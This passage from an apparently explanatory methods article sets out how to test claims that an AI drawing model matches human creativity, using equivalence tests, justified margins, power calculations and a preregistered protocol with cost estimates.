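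*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) suggests 0.4 standard deviations as a first estimate of the smallest difference worth finding in psychology. A study with two groups of 26 would miss a difference of that size about 70% of the time. An 80% chance of finding it requires about 100 people per group.

Models need repeated runs too. According to *evalci* (2026), one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

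### Showing that two groups are equal

A small study often finds no significant difference, even between groups that differ. Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often mistake such a result for evidence of no effect. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any difference is small. Researchers set a margin, the largest difference they consider unimportant, and test whether the data rule out a larger one in either direction. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely inside the margin.

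Rondini and colleagues' data show how this works. They described the generator as performing on par with non-experts because the Human-Inspired pictures' deficit of 0.07 was not significant (p = .052). With the standard error of about 0.036 that this p-value implies, the 90% interval is

−0.07 ± 1.645 × 0.036, or about −0.13 to −0.01

The data establish equivalence with a margin of 0.2 but not with a margin of 0.1, because the generator could be as much as 0.13 behind. Allowing for repeated drawings by the same people would increase the standard error to roughly 0.054 and widen the interval to between −0.16 and 0.02, but neither result would change.

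A statistically significant difference can still pass an equivalence test. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a study of how repetition affects belief in opinions, treats such effects as real but too small to care about. With a few more ratings, the gap of 0.07 could have become significant and still passed the equivalence test at 0.2.

For most claims about human level, researchers need only test whether the model falls short of people by more than the margin, because a model that is more creative than people has still reached human level.

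### How to justify a margin

The test's conclusion depends on the margin, so researchers need to justify their choice before they see the results. In medicine, for example, people with back pain rate its intensity on a 100-millimeter line. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives 9 millimeters as the smallest important difference, because that is the change at which patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". A drawing study could similarly show people pairs of drawings, ask whether one is more creative or the two are equal, and find the rating gap at which most people stop answering "equal".

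Researchers can also convert a margin into the chance that a randomly chosen picture by the model outscores one by a person. If both sets of scores follow normal curves with the same spread, a margin of 0.2 standard deviations means the model's picture scores higher in 56% of pairings when the model is ahead by that much and 44% when it is behind by that much. A margin of 0.4 gives 61% and 39%, which is hard to call a tie.

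A team could also base the margin on a known gap between groups of people. Artists led non-artists by 0.35 in Rondini and colleagues' study, so the team might call any difference under half of that unimportant. The Human-Inspired pictures would pass with that margin (0.175) but fail with a margin of a third of the gap (0.12). Either margin is defensible, so the team has to choose one before seeing the results. The team would also need to know what one unit means. Rondini and colleagues describe both linear models and beta regressions, and beta regressions usually report differences in log-odds. The article therefore does not make clear how large a difference of 0.07 is on the raters' seven-point scale.

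Two other ways of setting the margin are weaker here. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* used a conventional small effect, 0.1 standard deviations, because no earlier findings suggested a better figure. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of a brain-stimulation study, used the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. That makes sense for judging the original evidence. But it gives a margin of about 0.42 standard deviations for a study with 26 people per group, so basing the margin on a small study would make it easier for a model to pass.

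Strict margins require large samples. If each drawer makes twelve drawings with a correlation of 0.3, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 needs about 155 people and 155 model sessions for an 80% chance of confirming a true tie. Halving the margin to 0.1 quadruples both numbers.

### A complete protocol

The following design could test all four claims about one drawing agent. It assumes that drawings by the same person or from the same session correlate at 0.3, and it uses a margin of 0.2 standard deviations of average adults' scores on single drawings.

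1. **Register the plan.** The team publishes its claims, margin, rules for excluding data and analysis. It then chooses the model and prompt on practice shapes and fixes them.
2. **Make the shapes.** A program generates 24 new shapes for the main test and three for screening. Nobody publishes them before the test ends.
3. **Recruit the people.** A sample of 1,000 adults, balanced by age, sex and education to match the population, draws from the three screening shapes. The team invites back 200 of them at random, along with the 50 who scored highest. It also recruits 100 artists who exhibit or sell their work.
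4. **Collect the drawings.** Each person draws from 12 of the 24 shapes, chosen at random, at their own pace and with a bonus for originality. The model completes 200 sessions under the same instructions. Everyone lists ideas, chooses one and submits one drawing per shape in black lines of fixed width.
5. **Judge them.** Twelve lay raters score each drawing for originality and another twelve for effectiveness. Ten experts score a random fifth on both. A separate group guesses which drawings came from AI.
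6. **Check the method.** Before looking at the model's scores, the team compares two random halves of the 200 adults, which should show no real difference, and compares the artists with the adults, which should show a gap in originality.
7. **Analyze.** The team fits the mixed model separately to originality and effectiveness and reports 90% intervals for the model's score minus the people's.

The checks in step 6 follow *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which compares a model with itself and tests for effects already known to exist. If the judges can't tell the artists' drawings from the adults', a tie between the model and the artists would mean very little.

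| Claim | People who set the level | Result that counts as human level |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 200 randomly chosen adults | The interval's lower end is above −0.2 for both originality and effectiveness |
| Artists | 100 professional artists | The same, compared with the artists |
| Best individuals | The 50 highest scorers of 1,000 | The same, using only their drawings from the main test |
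| Variety | The same 200 adults | The model's effective number of subjects per shape is at least 80% of the people's, including at the interval's lower end |

If an interval's lower end is above 0, the model has surpassed that group on that measure.

If the model truly ties with a group, its chance of passing on a single measure is about 95% against the average adults, 86% against the artists and 82% against the best individuals. It has to pass on both originality and effectiveness, so its overall chance could be as low as 72% against the artists and 64% against the best individuals. Failing against either of these two groups would therefore be weak evidence that the model is worse, and a team that cares most about those comparisons should recruit more people for them. These figures assume that the model's lead or deficit is the same for every shape. If it varied between shapes with a standard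 deviation of 0.2, the chances would be lower, and using more shapes would raise them.

The top 50 make new drawings because some of them will have been lucky in the screening. Three drawings are a rough guide to ability, so the group would probably average about 0.85 standard deviations above the other adults, compared with 1.13 for the true top 5%. The standard for the best individuals is therefore a little easier to meet than its name suggests.

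To measure variety, the test would use about 100 drawings of each shape from the adults and 100 from the model. People who don't know which drawings came from the model would sort them by subject. To calculate the confidence interval, the team should resample whole people and sessions instead of single drawings, since one person's drawings may share a theme. The 80% figure is a judgment, and comparing one half of the adults with the other would show how much the ratio varies by chance.

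The design would need about 194,000 lay ratings for its 9,600 drawings, 3,000 of which come from the screening and need only originality scores. At the pay and pace of PainterBench's raters, these ratings would cost about $2,400 before platform fees. Finding 100 working artists who will each make a dozen drawings would be much harder than getting the ratings. Eisenmann and colleagues recruited half that many.
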